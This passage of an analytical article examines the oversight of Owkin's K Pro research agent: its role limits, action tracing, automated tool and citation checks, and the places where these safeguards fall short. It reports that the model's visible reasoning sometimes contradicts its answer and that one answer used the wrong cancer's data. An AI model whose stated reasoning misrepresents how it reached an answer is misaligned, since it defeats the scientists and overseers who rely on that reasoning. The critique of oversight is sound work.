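K Pro works only for logged-in users, and each user's role limits what it can do. Owkin says that K Pro isn't designed to start actions outside its assigned area and that every action can be traced to a user. Users can see its reasoning and any code it writes. Owkin tells them that expert review remains essential.

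Each day, Owkin measures how often K Pro chooses the right tool. Separate automated tests check that K Pro gives the tools the right settings. For literature searches, software checks that the papers K Pro cites exist. Owkin admits that an answer may still not match the papers' findings, and that its daily tests could be better at catching this.

These are useful checks, but some of Owkin's assurances go too far. The company argues that K Pro's charts can't be invented because they come from real patient data, but the CD137 answer used real data from the wrong cancer. Reading the model's reasoning won't catch every mistake either, since OwkinZero's reasoning sometimes contradicts its answer. Inspecting the code and the choice of patients is a better check.

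Small errors would matter more in longer tasks. Owkin doesn't publish how accurately K Pro chooses tools, but if it were right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make every choice correctly in about 67% of 20-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. An autonomous system would have to notice and correct its own mistakes, so Owkin would need to test whole projects as well as single steps.

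Tracing actions to a user also becomes less meaningful. If a scientist starts a campaign that runs hundreds of analyses, the log will contain the scientist's name, but perhaps nobody will have looked at most of them. K Pro should at least report every idea it tested, including the failures, so that a chance result doesn't look like a discovery.

Owkin will also need better records of changes to its models. In the index to Owkin's *Governance and security*, the entry on model versions is marked "REVIEW NEEDED", with a note that version numbers, release dates and a policy are missing. Without them, a company that repeats an analysis and gets a different answer can't easily tell whether the data or the model changed. The problem would be worse for a system that improves itself, because an error in a reusable workflow could spread to many later projects.

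Some decisions should need a person's approval even if K Pro becomes much more reliable. An experiment can use up an irreplaceable tumour sample, and a tumour board's advice can change a patient's treatment. At Gustave Roussy, the doctors could record each time they reject K Pro's advice and why, which would give Owkin a much better idea of where it can safely allow more autonomy.
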